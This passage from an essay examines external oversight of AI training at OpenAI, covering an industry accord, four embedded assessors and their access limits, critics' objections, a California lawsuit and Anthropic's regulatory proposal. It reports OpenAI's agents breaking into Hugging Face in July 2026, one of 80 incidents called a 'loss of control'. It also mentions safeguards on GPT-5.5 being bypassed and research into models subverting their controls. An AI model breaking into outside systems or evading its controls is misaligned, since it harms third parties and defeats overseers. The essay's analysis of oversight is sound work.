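The committee comes closest to a veto, since it is supposed to see that problems are fixed. But the accord doesn't specify what the committee must do after a bad report, and it doesn't give the auditor power to stop a run. The company chooses and pays the auditor and can keep the report private. The accord has no penalties and no enforcement agency, although the signatories accept that turning its steps into law over time may make sense.

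The accord does not require a quorum, but a lab could add one to this structure without much trouble by giving keys to the committee's members and the auditor. The auditor could then refuse to sign a change to the controls until the company had fixed a problem.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Outside groups were testing OpenAI's models long before the accord, but had no control over what happened next. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it reported outside evaluators' findings in its published safety documents "where possible and relevant". The British government's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a way round all the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the flaw, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version, so the public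 had to rely on the company's claim.

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. It linked the agreements to its commitments under the accord, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported.

| Assessor | What it examines | Important limit |
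|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI decides which staff it may speak to freely |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | One run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on unreleased models |
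| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

None of the published terms lets an assessor block a training run, a change to a control or a release. All four assessors can observe, and all expect to publish something.

Transluce has explained its position most fully. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it says that its staff will work at OpenAI's offices from early December and that their access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions before publication. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI supplies computing power and devices.

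Transluce can publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, and can complain to the committee directly. Outside researchers can therefore reach people who can delay a release without relying on the chief executive to pass on their concerns. But a six-week review would be far too slow to stop a training job that starts on Friday evening.

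Apollo Research's terms are similar. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six people would spend four months at OpenAI. Their subjects include training and the company's internal use of its models, so they have perhaps the best chance of coming across something like the weekend job. Under the disclosure rules quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

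Critics focused on the gap between these terms and Altman's promise. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors can investigate. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the limits the article describes match those the assessors have published.

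The most important criticism for training controls is Mowshowitz's, that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An assessor could find that a model behaves well without learning that somebody skipped the data review.

Staff may also be afraid to talk. Mowshowitz quotes three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration. All three had worked closely on METR's investigation of the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Mowshowitz takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified. An employee who noticed an unlogged run could reasonably hesitate to mention it to Apollo.

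The researchers in that investigation were also short of time. They had six days on site and gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. A keyholder with five minutes to check each manifest would be tempted to leave the checking to AI.

Before OpenAI announced the agreements, Apollo Research had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations might achieve little if their findings had little influence on development decisions. OpenAI could address this without handing out any keys by agreeing not to resume a run until the committee had answered an assessor's objection in writing. A chief executive would find that agreement easier to ignore than a signature requirement.

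### Courts and new laws

California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. ITPro's account doesn't mention any demand that outsiders approve training. If the state wins or settles, a court order could still impose conditions on how OpenAI trains its models, which the company's leaders couldn't repeal as they could an internal policy.

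Anthropic has proposed giving a public body some of this power. Its Advanced AI Framework, published in June 2026, recommends that developers of the most capable models test them for catastrophic risks, publish the results, and answer to a government agency "with the authority to act on the results" (Anthropic, 2026). Such an agency could do more than any of OpenAI's four assessors, but it would act on finished tests, which a lab might never run on a model it kept to itself. Anthropic also planned to publish a proposal on the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators by 15 December 2026, but didn't list the power to withhold approval among the topics.
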